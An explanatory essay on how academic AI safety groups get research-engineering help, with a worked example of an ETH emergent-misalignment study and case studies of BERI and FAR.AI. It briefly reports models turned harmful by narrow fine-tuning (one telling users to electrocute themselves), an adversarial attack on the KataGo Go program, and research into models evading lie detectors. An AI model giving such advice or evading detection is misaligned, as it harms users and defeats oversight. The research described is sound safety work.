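# Research-engineering teams for academic AI safety researchers: models, tradeoffs and precedents

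## Why academic AI safety researchers are short of engineers

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers ask, for example, whether a language model will deceive its users, what happens inside the model when it does, and how to keep control of AI systems that act with little supervision. Much of this work happens at the companies that build the largest models, and some at non-profits, government institutes and universities. A principal investigator (PI) leads each university group, sets its research direction and is responsible for its grants. Students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the hands-on work.

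Some academic safety research is mathematics or philosophy and needs time more than equipment. Experimental research relies heavily on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because outsiders can seldom modify a company's closed model or study its internals. University researchers are free to publish what they find, which matters more as companies publish less. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), four leaders of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, complained that Google DeepMind no longer publishes the technical details of its leading models and has introduced six-month embargoes on papers.

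### One experiment and the work inside it

In many of these experiments, researchers fine-tune an open model of moderate size, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. They produce several variants this way, test each for a behaviour that bears on safety, and release the code.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a large version of this experiment at ETH Zürich for *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. In the first demonstration, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned only on insecure code told users to electrocute themselves. To find out which kinds of misbehaviour spread this way, the ETH group fine-tuned eight models, of 4 to 70 billion parameters, on each of thirteen datasets, producing 104 variants. Twelve of the datasets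 also had a control version with the same questions and good answers. If every model was also trained on every control, the total comes to 200 training runs.

The idea can be described in a paragraph, but most of the labour went into implementing it, starting with the data. The group collected 49 dataset files from earlier papers, converted them to one format, and added a check that rejects malformed files before a run begins. Their 3,202 test questions came from published benchmarks, and they had to remove duplicates and multiple-choice questions that make no sense without the choices. Each question also needed a subject label, so that a model fine-tuned on bad code would not be tested on questions about code. GPT-5 proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed every one.

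Training also takes engineering work. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte graphics chip (GPU) can hold, so somebody has to split it across several chips and keep them synchronized. A smaller problem, and one that is easier to miss, is that the model should learn only from the answers in the examples, but the published chat formats do not mark where an answer begins. The ETH code therefore formats each conversation twice, with and without the answer, and takes the difference. If a model's format breaks this method, the run stops. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of the same effect on three models and 24 datasets, instead looks for the marker text specific to each model. The problem is of no scientific interest, but an error in either solution would have made the results wrong.

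Testing is an even bigger job. The ETH group drew ten answers to each free-form question, which for 104 variants means as many as 3.3 million answers. Two other AI models graded them for behaviour and, separately, for coherence. One was a commercial service, and the other was a 70-billion-parameter model that the group had to host itself. Somebody also had to notice and fix a flaw in the grading. In one set of questions the user only objects, "Are you sure?", and a grader that could not see the earlier conversation was liable to mark a sensible short reply as incoherent. A guide for software engineers from BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, lists similar chores, such as finding out why half of an overnight test run failed, coping with online services that time out, and retrying missing samples.

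Surprising results call for more checks and more runs. One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed whatever the group trained it on. Its average shift was 0.001, on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable behaviour and the most susceptible model reached 0.565. Because a bug could have produced this result, Domingues and colleagues confirmed that the training had converged and that the changes were active during the tests. They then suggested that the result might reflect their fine-tuning method, which altered the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. They did not repeat the training with different random seeds, because that would have taken "substantially more GPU compute and training time". Their margins of error therefore exclude variation between training runs.

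A lack of compute (processor time, mostly on graphics chips, or GPUs) stopped them there, and hiring an engineer does not add chips. But the two shortages overlap, because an engineer can help a group use its existing chips more fully. BlueDot gives the hypothetical example of raising a GPU's use from 30% of its capacity to 90%, which would triple what a group gets from it. Whether engineering is the main constraint on a given group remains an open question.

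The last step is to release the code with documentation good enough for a stranger to run it. Machine learning research in general falls short most visibly at this step. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) examined 3,474 code repositories behind papers at three leading conferences of 2024. About 80% of the repositories were not packaged for automatic installation, and few showed signs of automated tests. At one of the conferences, 95% had a readme file, but only 39% had either of the two usual files that list the other software the code depends on. The survey went by file names, so it will have missed some repositories that met these standards in an unusual way, though hardly enough to change the overall result.

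### Why a university group struggles to get it done

Wolter and Veeramacheneni concede that a group finishes sooner if it skips the testing and documentation they recommend, and groups race one another to publish. Doctoral students need papers to get a job, and a well-built test suite mostly helps whoever works on the code next. Even software engineering researchers feel this pressure. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026), a critique of publishing in that field, quotes one who asked why anyone would build and maintain a good tool when it "does not really lead to more papers". An academic interviewed for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), which covers people who apply AI to social problems, said that a system may run just long enough to yield a paper, and that colleagues do not always value the engineering effort of keeping it going. Another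 recalled a common way for such projects to end, in which the student graduates and nobody takes over.

The obvious solution for a machine-learning group is to hire a research engineer, who builds and runs the software and experiments for a research project. Universities more often use the title research software engineer (RSE), which covers professionals who write software for research in any field. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps, now do part of this work, but someone still has to check their output.

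Grant funding makes it hard to hire and keep engineers. Grants commonly last about three years, but software needs upkeep for as long as people use it. If a PI takes nine months to fill a post on a three-year grant, the engineer gets 27 months of work and has good reason to start looking for another job well before the grant ends. A group's need for an engineer also varies over time. An experiment like the one at ETH Zürich could keep an engineer busy for months and then leave little to do until the next one, and a single group can rarely pay for the gap. Nor can a PI count on getting another grant. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, although its total funding held steady, and that the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Some departments have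 plenty of money. Median research spending in American computing departments that grant doctorates rose by about half between 2020 and 2025, but in the latest year the growth came from the richest departments.

Pay is another reason for the shortage, though the best figures cover researchers and so are only indirect evidence about engineers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 American AI researchers to government employment records. In 2021 the top 1% earned $1.94 million a year in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. A lab wouldn't hire its engineers from that group, so a more useful finding is that the earnings of researchers who left for industry rose 63% compared with similar people who changed jobs within academia. University engineering jobs also have low status. The Federation of American Scientists'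 *Emerging Technology* counts the research software engineer among the lower-status staff jobs that people can take only by giving up the pay and prestige of a professor's career, and observes that many leave academia instead. In *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), experts complained that industry poaches skilled technical staff, so that a whole department may depend on one person, or on a professor who looks after the machines unpaid. They were talking about teaching, but students and researchers often rely on the same machines and the same person to maintain them.

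Hiring an engineer at a university is slow even when there is money for it. A new kind of post usually needs a job description, a place on the university's pay scale and several approvals before anyone can advertise it. A 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr), *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* ("AI has sped up science, and is hollowing out the universities"), says that university researchers have to apply for funds, buy equipment, recruit engineers and then queue for computing time. A researcher who joins an AI company can skip all of these steps. People in AI safety have long made the same complaint, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit, was already acting on it in 2017.

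### The distance from the companies

The companies were short of engineers too. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Andy Jones, an Anthropic employee, wrote that a lack of engineers was limiting the company's safety work and that several other safety organisations felt the same. Jones traced this need for engineers to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, safety researchers could mostly only predict what might go wrong, but GPT-3 gave them a real system to experiment on. The experiments ran on custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to work with software like this. Researchers had previously written rough prototypes for engineers to clean up, but Jones argued that the prototype itself now required serious engineering.

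The post was a recruiting advertisement written from an industry perspective, and its list of places to apply included companies and non-profits but no universities. One comment beneath it qualified the post by noting that Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, had received about 500 applications for a training course with 30 places. Many people wanted to help, but the organisations lacked experienced engineers.

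Companies could respond by paying more and by letting the two jobs merge. Jones reported that Anthropic did not distinguish sharply between researchers and engineers, and according to *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026), the company has since pointed out that engineers have been first authors of its papers. A university can also list an engineer as first author, but first authorship is worth much less to someone who is not pursuing a professorship.

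The gap in compute is easier to measure. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. If those are 80-gigabyte chips, the self-hosted grader in the ETH experiment would occupy two of the four before any training began. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and companies now make over 90% of those models. A safety researcher does not need to match that computing power to fine-tune an open model, but open models are growing too, and the queue for public machines is getting longer. In October 2026, Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reported that academics were turning to the private sector for computing.

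Most of the evidence on engineering staff is testimony. The leaders of Stanford HAI say that universities lack "the right balance of researchers and software engineers", and that only industry has large teams in which the two work together. They are not neutral, because they would like to build such teams at their own institute, but they are well placed to know what even a rich university lacks.

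Researchers' career choices are better evidence. Zhang Yaqi's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (2026) ("Top American professors leave in batches for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants") relays a report by The Information on that year's departures. Among them were Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both went to Meta and had earlier worked together on DecodingTrust, an academic benchmark for the trustworthiness of language models. Joey Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, said that anyone with a company's resources would find it very hard to go back to research with graduate students who have very little equipment. Anca Dragan, also of Berkeley, said she joined DeepMind to do safety research. According to 爱范儿, she needed the data, compute and budget that safety work on the most advanced models requires.

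The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats unequal access to compute as a main cause of the widening divide in AI research. It also lists the lack of evidence on workable solutions as a gap.

### Three questions and a baseline

Several kinds of organisation now lend engineers to university researchers or build tools for them. They describe their work in similar terms, but they differ in who employs the engineers, who chooses the projects and who directs the daily work.

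The employer sets the salary, determines how quickly a post can be filled, and decides whether to keep the engineer when a project ends. A non-profit can ignore a university's pay scale, but its staff may have trouble getting accounts on the university's machines. Whoever chooses the projects decides which researchers get help, and a funder with firm views about AI risk may choose differently from a committee of professors. Who directs the daily work is less visible than who employs the engineer or chooses the projects, but it may matter most to the engineer. An embedded engineer, who works inside one research group for months or years, will usually take instructions from the PI, whoever pays the salary. In a pooled team, whose members move between groups as needed, an engineering manager may decide how they do the work and when they stop.

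The simplest arrangement is a cash grant that the lab uses to hire its own engineers. The university employs them, and the PI chooses the projects and directs the work. This is the baseline for judging every other arrangement, and it is stronger than it looks. The PI knows what the group needs, the engineers' knowledge stays in the group for as long as they do, and no intermediary takes a share of the money. In-kind support, meaning staff time or computing instead of money, can seem free to the lab while costing the funder more than a salary would.

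But money would not remove the constraints of the pay scale, slow hiring and the three-year horizon. A PI free to spend the money might also hire another student. This could mean that engineering was never the real shortage, or only that the PI, too, needs papers. So even a useful engineering team is justified only if it gave researchers something that the same sum in cash would not have bought.

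## Hiring engineers for a university lab: BERI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity that hires people and buys equipment for university researchers whose universities would do it slowly or not at all. It aims to reduce existential risks, which threaten the survival or long-term future of human civilization, and it began by helping researchers who study such risks from AI. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath took over in 2020, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement.

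BERI's first regular client was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CHAI's researchers want to replace AI systems that pursue a fixed objective with systems that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) counted nine faculty investigators, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, and a staff of five.

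### The 2017 proposal

BERI's first jobs for CHAI were small. When a CHAI workshop fell outside university staff's working hours, BERI found an event coordinator. It also lent CHAI a web developer while CHAI hired its own through the university's process. Smitha Milli, an incoming doctoral student who had built and maintained the website, wrote that the developer usually finished requests the same day and needed almost no oversight. Later in 2017, BERI cited both jobs in a proposal asking Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for money to supply engineers in the same way.

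The proposal listed six contract roles for CHAI in rough order of priority, starting with a machine learning engineer. The engineer would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce published results in a form CHAI could use, implement theoretical algorithms, and measure which algorithms performed better. Lower-priority roles included a Python developer to resolve conflicts between software packages, a typesetter and an illustrator. BERI also wanted engineers to help CHAI develop a virtual assistant. That project seems not to have got far, since three years later Russell still listed personal digital assistants among the possible future applications of CHAI's theory.

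BERI argued for a separate engineer because cleaning up code for release does little for a young academic, who needs papers, but gives someone headed for industry work to show employers. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but an engineer who is building a portfolio for industry will probably leave, taking their knowledge of the lab's code with them.

BERI's standard policy was to try people out on small projects, typically for two months, before offering them work that would need much training or attention from the lab. It expected to go through several people for some roles and budgeted for the extra trials. BERI considered this one of its main advantages over a university research group. Trials are especially useful to a lab with no experienced engineer to interview candidates. They also have drawbacks that BERI did not discuss. A good engineer with a permanent job would have to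 give it up for two months of guaranteed work, and if two candidates in a row failed, the third would start in the fifth month.

That matters because the budget ran for only 18 months. BERI asked for $162,490 for its own core operations and $241,400 for CHAI's contractors. Core costs came to 67 cents for every dollar spent on contractors, which is a lot for an intermediary, although BERI was also setting up a new organisation and hoped to serve other groups. The contractors' share was about $161,000 a year, and it had to cover all six roles and the trials. BERI could hire faster than a university, but 18 months is half the length of a typical research grant, so it could not offer engineers more security than a university could. BERI itself said it was hard to run this kind of organisation without being able to guarantee people a year's work.

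### Two grants and a software library

Open Philanthropy granted the full $403,890 in July 2017. According to its public notice of the grant, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, it did so because universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. The notice mentions research engineers only as people BERI might hire in future.

A second grant was for engineers alone. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a listing by Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, records it as $250,000 in January 2019, slightly more than the whole contractor budget of 2017. Open Philanthropy explained that, after talking to various professors and students, it believed CHAI "could make more progress with more engineering support". Professors and students have little reason to refuse free engineers, so their opinion is weak evidence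 of need. Open Philanthropy's decision to send the money through BERI is more informative, because it had already given money directly to the university to launch CHAI and could presumably have paid for engineers the same way.

The grant was small for a centre of CHAI's size. At an illustrative $125,000 a year per engineer, including overheads, it would have paid for two person-years of work, shared among about 30 researchers.

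There is little public information about what the money bought. BERI was advertising for a machine learning engineer for CHAI in 2018, but neither grant notice includes the name of anyone BERI hired or an account of the results. The best clue is *imitation*, a library of algorithms that learn from demonstrations. CHAI (2019) announced in July 2019 that Steven Wang, Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer had released it. Two of its algorithms, GAIL and AIRL, were in common use at CHAI. Both train one network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from an expert's, and reward the learner when that network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. AIRL is also meant to recover the goal behind the expert's behaviour, which is close to CHAI's central problem.

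Wang was the main developer of the original code, according to *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a later version. The work matches the engineer's duties in BERI's proposal almost item by item, and it came out six months after the second grant. But neither the announcement nor the paper mentions BERI or Wang's employer in 2019. The dates and duties would fit a BERI engineer, but also an intern or a student.

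Whoever paid for it, the library is a good example of what such an engineer can contribute. If researchers compare a new algorithm with badly implemented older ones, the new one looks better than it is, and small programming details can be enough to cause this. Gleave and colleagues therefore tested their versions on five simulated bodies that had to learn to move. Most came close to the expert's performance, but AIRL did barely better than chance on the standard four-legged "Ant". The original paper had reported success with a customised Ant. A student who needed AIRL for a comparison might have spent weeks looking for a bug.

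The library also needed work long after its release. Wang had written it in TensorFlow, and the developers later moved it to PyTorch, a rival framework. By the time of the 2022 paper, automated tests covered 98% of the code, whereas Wolter and Veeramacheneni found few signs of tests in the research code they surveyed. The developers had approved 103 changes in six months, while none of the six alternatives they examined had more than seven. The maintainers of Stable Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning package, dropped their own imitation algorithms in favour of the library's. Much of this later work came from outside CHAI. Six of the paper's ten authors gave an affiliation with FAR.AI, a non-profit that has described its model by comparing it with BERI's.

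The paper's contribution list also complicates BERI's argument about careers. Researchers at Berkeley wrote a good deal of the code themselves. Toyer implemented early versions of several algorithms, Scott Emmons led the first move to PyTorch, and Erik Jenner added a method that learns from people's preferences between two examples of behaviour. They evidently did not consider the work a waste of time, perhaps because they needed the algorithms for their own research. Wang, the main developer, gave ETH Zürich as his affiliation in 2022, so he had not simply left for industry.

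BERI was right about recognition, though. Russell's 2020 report lists fourteen "specific outputs", all books or papers, although the *imitation* library had been public for over a year. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) includes the library in its list of publications, because by then there was a paper about it.

### From one centre to 37 groups

BERI went on to hire engineers for other universities. In November 2021 it advertised for a full-time machine learning engineer to work with the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The engineer would build a software library for Seldonian algorithms, which let a user set safety constraints that the trained system must satisfy with high probability. BERI had money for at least a year, which it expected to be enough to build the library's core. Further work depended on raising more money.

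A reader interested in the job asked how useful the library would be for AI safety. BERI's representative did not know of any public discussion of this, but pointed to the laboratory's paper and the judgement of the Long-Term Future Fund, which was paying for the project. In 2017 BERI had planned for its executive director to vet every task for its impact and for whether someone else could do it. In the Amherst case, the laboratory supplied the idea, and an outside fund seems to have been largely responsible for deciding that it was worth an engineer's salary.

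Researchers apply to BERI for general support. In July 2023, BERI invited applications from university groups and individual academics whose research fits its mission. Those it selected would start as trial collaborators and receive free services. Its examples of common help were buying equipment, software and food, providing an Uber account, and hiring experts for research support. Hiring engineers would fall under the last of these. From 2017 to July 2023, BERI provided over $6 million of what it described as administrative and operational support.

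In January 2024 BERI was working with 37 university groups. Its full-time core staff had just doubled, from one person to two.

BERI has not published how much of its help is engineering, but the grants suggest the share is small. Open Philanthropy gave $2,047,268 through BERI for a single cohort of MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. Good Ventures lists another $500,000 for stipends, software and compute for CHAI's interns. Each grant is at least twice the $250,000 for engineers. The Future of Life Institute's notice of a $481,000 grant for BERI's work with CHAI, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023), does not break down the spending, so some of that money may have gone to engineers. BERI had received about $17 million from all sources by July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry.

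### Quick to hire, but left to the lab to manage

BERI's strength is that it finds and pays the kind of person the lab asks for, but leaves the lab in charge of what that person does each day. For the researcher, this is very close to a cash grant, but without the university's hiring process. BERI can also end an arrangement after two months, or move money from one role to another if the lab's needs change.

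The arrangement works best for jobs like the website, where Milli could describe what she wanted in an email and easily see whether the developer had done it. In research engineering, though, the person who writes the code has to understand the experiment, and a mistake may show up only as a slightly wrong result. Someone has to explain the research, review the code and decide when it is good enough. BERI was not set up to do this. Its executive director in 2017 was also a full-time researcher who wanted to give BERI at most one day a week, and the other core posts in the proposal were for a deputy, an operations manager and a writer. With two full-time staff and 37 client groups, BERI could hardly have reviewed the code itself.

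So the job of managing engineers falls to the lab, and often to a student. Gleave managed the *imitation* project and reviewed its code, and was a doctoral student at CHAI for much of that time. Gleave was good at it and went on to FAR.AI. Other labs may have no student who can manage an engineer, and a weak engineer there could go unnoticed for months.

Being a lab's only engineer is also hard on the engineer, who has no senior engineer to learn from and nobody to take over during an absence. At Amherst, BERI was looking for one person to create a whole library in about a year. Colleagues in the lab can teach an engineer a great deal about research, which will attract people who want to become researchers, but they are also the least likely to stay in an engineering job.

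### Satisfaction and hours saved

BERI proposed to judge its success mainly by whether researchers felt satisfied and supported. It also planned to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked, and perhaps estimates of the hours it saved researchers. It would share these records with funders but not publish them.

BERI published the results of a survey it sent in January 2022 to 58 people across 14 university collaborations. The 28 who replied did so anonymously. On average, they estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort on their part. Only one respondent thought BERI had slowed any project down. Several praised its speed, and one especially liked how little administrative time BERI required.

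These are good results for an administrative service, but they are less convincing because half the people asked did not reply, and those who did were rating a free service they presumably wanted to keep. The averages also give each person equal weight, whether BERI had helped with one project or twenty. There is little evidence here about engineers, because none of the published comments mentions engineers or software, although BERI removed identifying details.

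Hours saved is a reasonable measure when a researcher would otherwise have done the same task. Milli, for example, knew roughly how long the website used to take her. But without an engineer, a software library might never be built, in which case there are no hours to save. If a student would have built it, the estimate has to subtract the time that student now spends supervising the engineer. Hours saved also leaves out the benefit to people outside the lab who use the code, which may be most of the benefit of *imitation*. For software libraries, it would be more useful to count outside users or check whether the code still runs two years later.

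The survey's question about projects that would not have happened without BERI is better than either measure, because it at least addresses what BERI changed. But it compares BERI's help with no help. Respondents did not have to say what they would have done with the same money, or how much of their own grants they would have spent to keep the service.

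## A shared engineering team that became a research institute: FAR.AI

FAR.AI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that does its own research on making advanced AI systems safe. It started in 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), which was set up to recruit, train and manage engineers and lend them to AI safety researchers elsewhere. Unlike BERI, which found the person a lab asked for and left the lab to manage them, FAR also offered to manage the engineers. This should have suited labs that had nobody able to supervise an engineer, but by the end of 2023 FAR.AI was doing most of its work in-house.

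### "A technical team as a service"

FAR.AI grew out of one researcher's plan to hire engineers. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy granted $425,800 to Ethan Perez, a language model researcher close to finishing a doctorate at New York University. Perez planned to hire and supervise four engineers, so the grant came to about $106,000 for each, including equipment. Good Ventures lists the grant under an earlier name, the Language Model Safety Fund.

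By July 2022 Perez had three co-leaders, all doctoral students: Adam Gleave and Scott Emmons at Berkeley, and Claudia Shi at Columbia. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no good way to recruit them and no institution to employ them. They also knew of capable people who wanted to work on AI safety but could not find a way into the field. FAR would employ these people to help the researchers.

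FAR expected to support many of the same people as BERI, but described its own service as "a technical team as a service" and BERI's as "operations as a service". FAR chose the engineers and kept them on its own team. It also worked mainly with individual researchers, while BERI worked with whole labs.

FAR hired its research engineers on renewable contracts of six to twelve months at $50 to $100 an hour, or roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year for full-time work. Engineers could work remotely and, if necessary, part-time for at least 20 hours a week. The contracts were longer than BERI's two-month trials but still short for this kind of work, since an engineer who spent the first two months learning a research problem might have only four left to work on it. FAR also advertised the jobs as a way to gain skills and mentorship. That would attract beginners, who need the most supervision, but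 three of FAR's four leaders were still finishing their doctorates.

Researchers paid nothing at first because FAR covered the cost from its general funding. It planned to charge heavy users at cost later, either from their existing grants or from money it would help them raise. If more people wanted help than the team could support, FAR would favour the research it thought most promising, which was another difference from BERI. A professor with a sound project that FAR considered unimportant could end up without an engineer.

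At launch, the team mainly served its four leaders. The only outside partners FAR named were the labs of David Krueger at Cambridge and Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley, and both collaborations were trials. There is little public information about how they went.

### The long tail of research agendas

Later in 2022 Gleave described a more ambitious purpose for FAR. Gleave thought that large teams were pursuing only a few approaches to AI safety, mostly interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and training models on human feedback. Many other, very different ideas each had only one to three people working on them. Gleave believed that many of these ideas could grow but had not because they lacked institutional support. The big organisations were sensibly concentrating on their own plans. FAR would therefore supply engineers and junior scientists to outside research leads, see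 which ideas worked, and invest more in those.

This is a good argument for sharing engineers. Someone with an untested idea cannot justify hiring a team, but a pooled team can try the idea for six months and move on if it fails. However, finding the best ideas this way does not require the person with the idea to stay at a university. Gleave said at the time that FAR might eventually want to bring some or all of the research leads in-house.

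Gleave also thought demand for the service already showed "product-market fit". Demand for a free service is weak evidence of that, as with BERI. Charging heavy users would have been a better test, but it is not clear that FAR ever did so.

### An attack on a Go program

One early project shows how the work was divided. KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses that an opponent could still exploit. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so only the adversary learned. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

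The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The trick worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it. The researchers added the rule and trained the adversary again. This time it lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though human amateurs could beat it easily. Training it took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it unaided to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

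The first author, Tony Wang, was at MIT, not on FAR's staff. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Wang invented and programmed the adversary's search method and ran and analysed many of the experiments. People at FAR took on more self-contained jobs. Tom Tseng tested the attack on other Go programs and ran many of the evaluations. Nora Belrose programmed the passing rule and some simpler attacks for comparison, and Joseph Miller built a website to display the games. Gleave, who listed both Berkeley and FAR as affiliations, managed the project, wrote the core of the paper and helped run the computing cluster.

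Wang, an outside researcher, therefore got several extra people and a manager to help with the project. Wang was not a professor, though, and did much of the hardest programming instead of handing the idea to engineers. The project also came partly from FAR itself. Michael Dennis at Berkeley had inspired it by constructing a board position that fooled KataGo, but the attack built on a method that Gleave and others had published in 2020, and FAR had already named KataGo as a target when it advertised for its first engineers. Gleave helped run FAR and was also one of the researchers it was set up to support.

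The sequel was much closer to an in-house project. Tseng was the first author of *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), Wang was one of three advisers, and every author except Wang was at FAR.AI. Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending KataGo. In one, they spent nine rounds training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary with less than 5% as much training won 81% of its games against it. To test whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, they also trained a Go program with a different type of network to professional level, but the ring attack beat it too.

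A doctoral student would have struggled to run so many long training jobs alone. It also helped that Tseng had worked on the original attack. Tseng was still at FAR.AI in July 2026. That stay is much longer than FAR's first contracts, which lasted a year at most, and longer than a typical university research grant.

### From five technical staff to twenty

*What's New at FAR.AI*, an overview FAR.AI published around the end of 2023, records the change. By then the organisation had 11.5 full-time-equivalent staff, only five of them technical. It did most of its work in-house and collaborated with outside researchers who had overlapping interests. It wanted to help develop more research agendas but said its researchers and engineers had limited time. It had found "other ways to support other organizations", chiefly a shared office in Berkeley with about 40 members. It also ran workshops and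 had built a computing cluster for its staff and partner organisations.

The change was still incomplete. *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), FAR.AI's review of its research that year, credits Wang with heading the Go team. But FAR.AI, which in 2022 had planned to help academics carry out their own projects, now described its mission as developing research that was too large for individual academics and too early-stage for most companies.

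According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), several funders then committed over $30 million during 2025 to support FAR.AI's expansion, and FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. By July 2026, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed 43 staff, 20 of them technical, counting a policy researcher and a project manager.

FAR.AI organises its researchers into pods, small standing teams that can move between projects. *Head of Engineering (Research)*, a job advertisement, offered $200,000 to $350,000 a year for someone to manage the pod leaders and increase their number from three to five. The pods study, among other things, whether lie detectors make AI models more honest or merely better at evading detection. They also try to break the safeguards on leading companies' models, sometimes before release. Another advertisement, *Research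 Lead*, sought someone to set a research agenda and build a team around it, with more emphasis on influencing AI companies and governments than on academic publication. Jobera (2026), a job board, listed the salary as $170,000 to $270,000. Gleave had considered bringing such leads in-house in 2022.

FAR.AI still works with academics. Its July 2026 list of collaborators had seven names, including five professors and Claudia Shi, one of its original leaders. The list does not show who chose the projects or whose engineers did the work. In 2022, the initial ideas were supposed to come from outside FAR.AI. The clearest sign that this has changed is its late 2026 description of itself, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, in which in-house researchers develop new solutions, and events and grants "build a broader research field around our initial ideas".

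### Why the service did not last

FAR.AI does not seem to have fully explained in public why it stopped concentrating on lending engineers. The closest it came was saying in 2023 that staff time was limited. It had only five technical staff, so lending two to a university would have used 40% of its research capacity. It was also particularly keen to hire senior engineers, or scientists with their own research plans, which suggests that experienced people were the scarcest. But a staff shortage can explain only why the service stayed small, not why FAR.AI put its new people into its own pods as its technical staff quadrupled.

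In *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave said that non-profits often develop an idea and try to pass it on, "but there's no one to pick it up". FAR.AI therefore wanted to cover every stage, from early research to large-scale tests to persuading companies and governments to use the results. This reason applies better to FAR.AI's later growth, since it explains why the institute runs events and advises governments but not why an engineer could not spend six months in a professor's lab during early research.

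Gleave had not lost interest in the original idea, either. The notes to an October 2023 interview on the AGI Show, *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)*, list an "agency model to support AI safety researchers" among the ideas for impact that he mentioned. That sounds very much like what FAR had set out to be 15 months earlier, and he would be unlikely to recommend the model if he thought it had failed.

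Other explanations are inferences. One is that funders prefer organisations that publish their own papers, which are easier to show a funder than help with someone else's. FAR.AI did advertise its 13 papers prominently in 2023, but its grants from Open Philanthropy offer little support for this explanation. FAR.AI could have spent the $625,000 it received in general support on lending engineers (*FAR AI — General Support (2022)*). Another $1.8 million, in 2024, was for events and outreach (*FAR AI — AI Field Building*).

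Open Philanthropy also kept funding a kind of research support after its first grant for Perez's engineers. It gave $463,693 over 18 months for projects that Perez led, then $645,750 in January 2024 for independent researchers whom Perez would mentor. It made another grant for the same purpose later that year. Open Philanthropy first listed that grant at $2.4 million, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)*, a copy of what appears to be the same record, gives $680,000 after an update in September 2025. Even at the lower figure, funding was available to help a researcher with a strong record, but it is less clear whether anyone would have paid to help a wider group of professors.

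The engineers' own ambitions probably mattered too. FAR.AI now makes little distinction between engineers and scientists, and encourages engineers to propose their own research. Good engineers can get similar freedom at AI companies, along with higher pay, so FAR.AI has reason to offer it. For example, Belrose, who was on the early team, programmed comparison attacks for the Go paper and then led the development of the tuned lens, a tool for seeing what a language model would predict at each stage of its internal processing. An organisation that trains people well enough to do this will find it hard to keep them working on other people's ideas. Still, one career is not much evidence, and FAR.AI has not said that engineers asked for the change.

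There is also no good test of whether engineers produce better research when their leader works at the same organization. The second Go paper was a larger undertaking than most university groups could manage, but the first, which had an outside lead, discovered the weakness.

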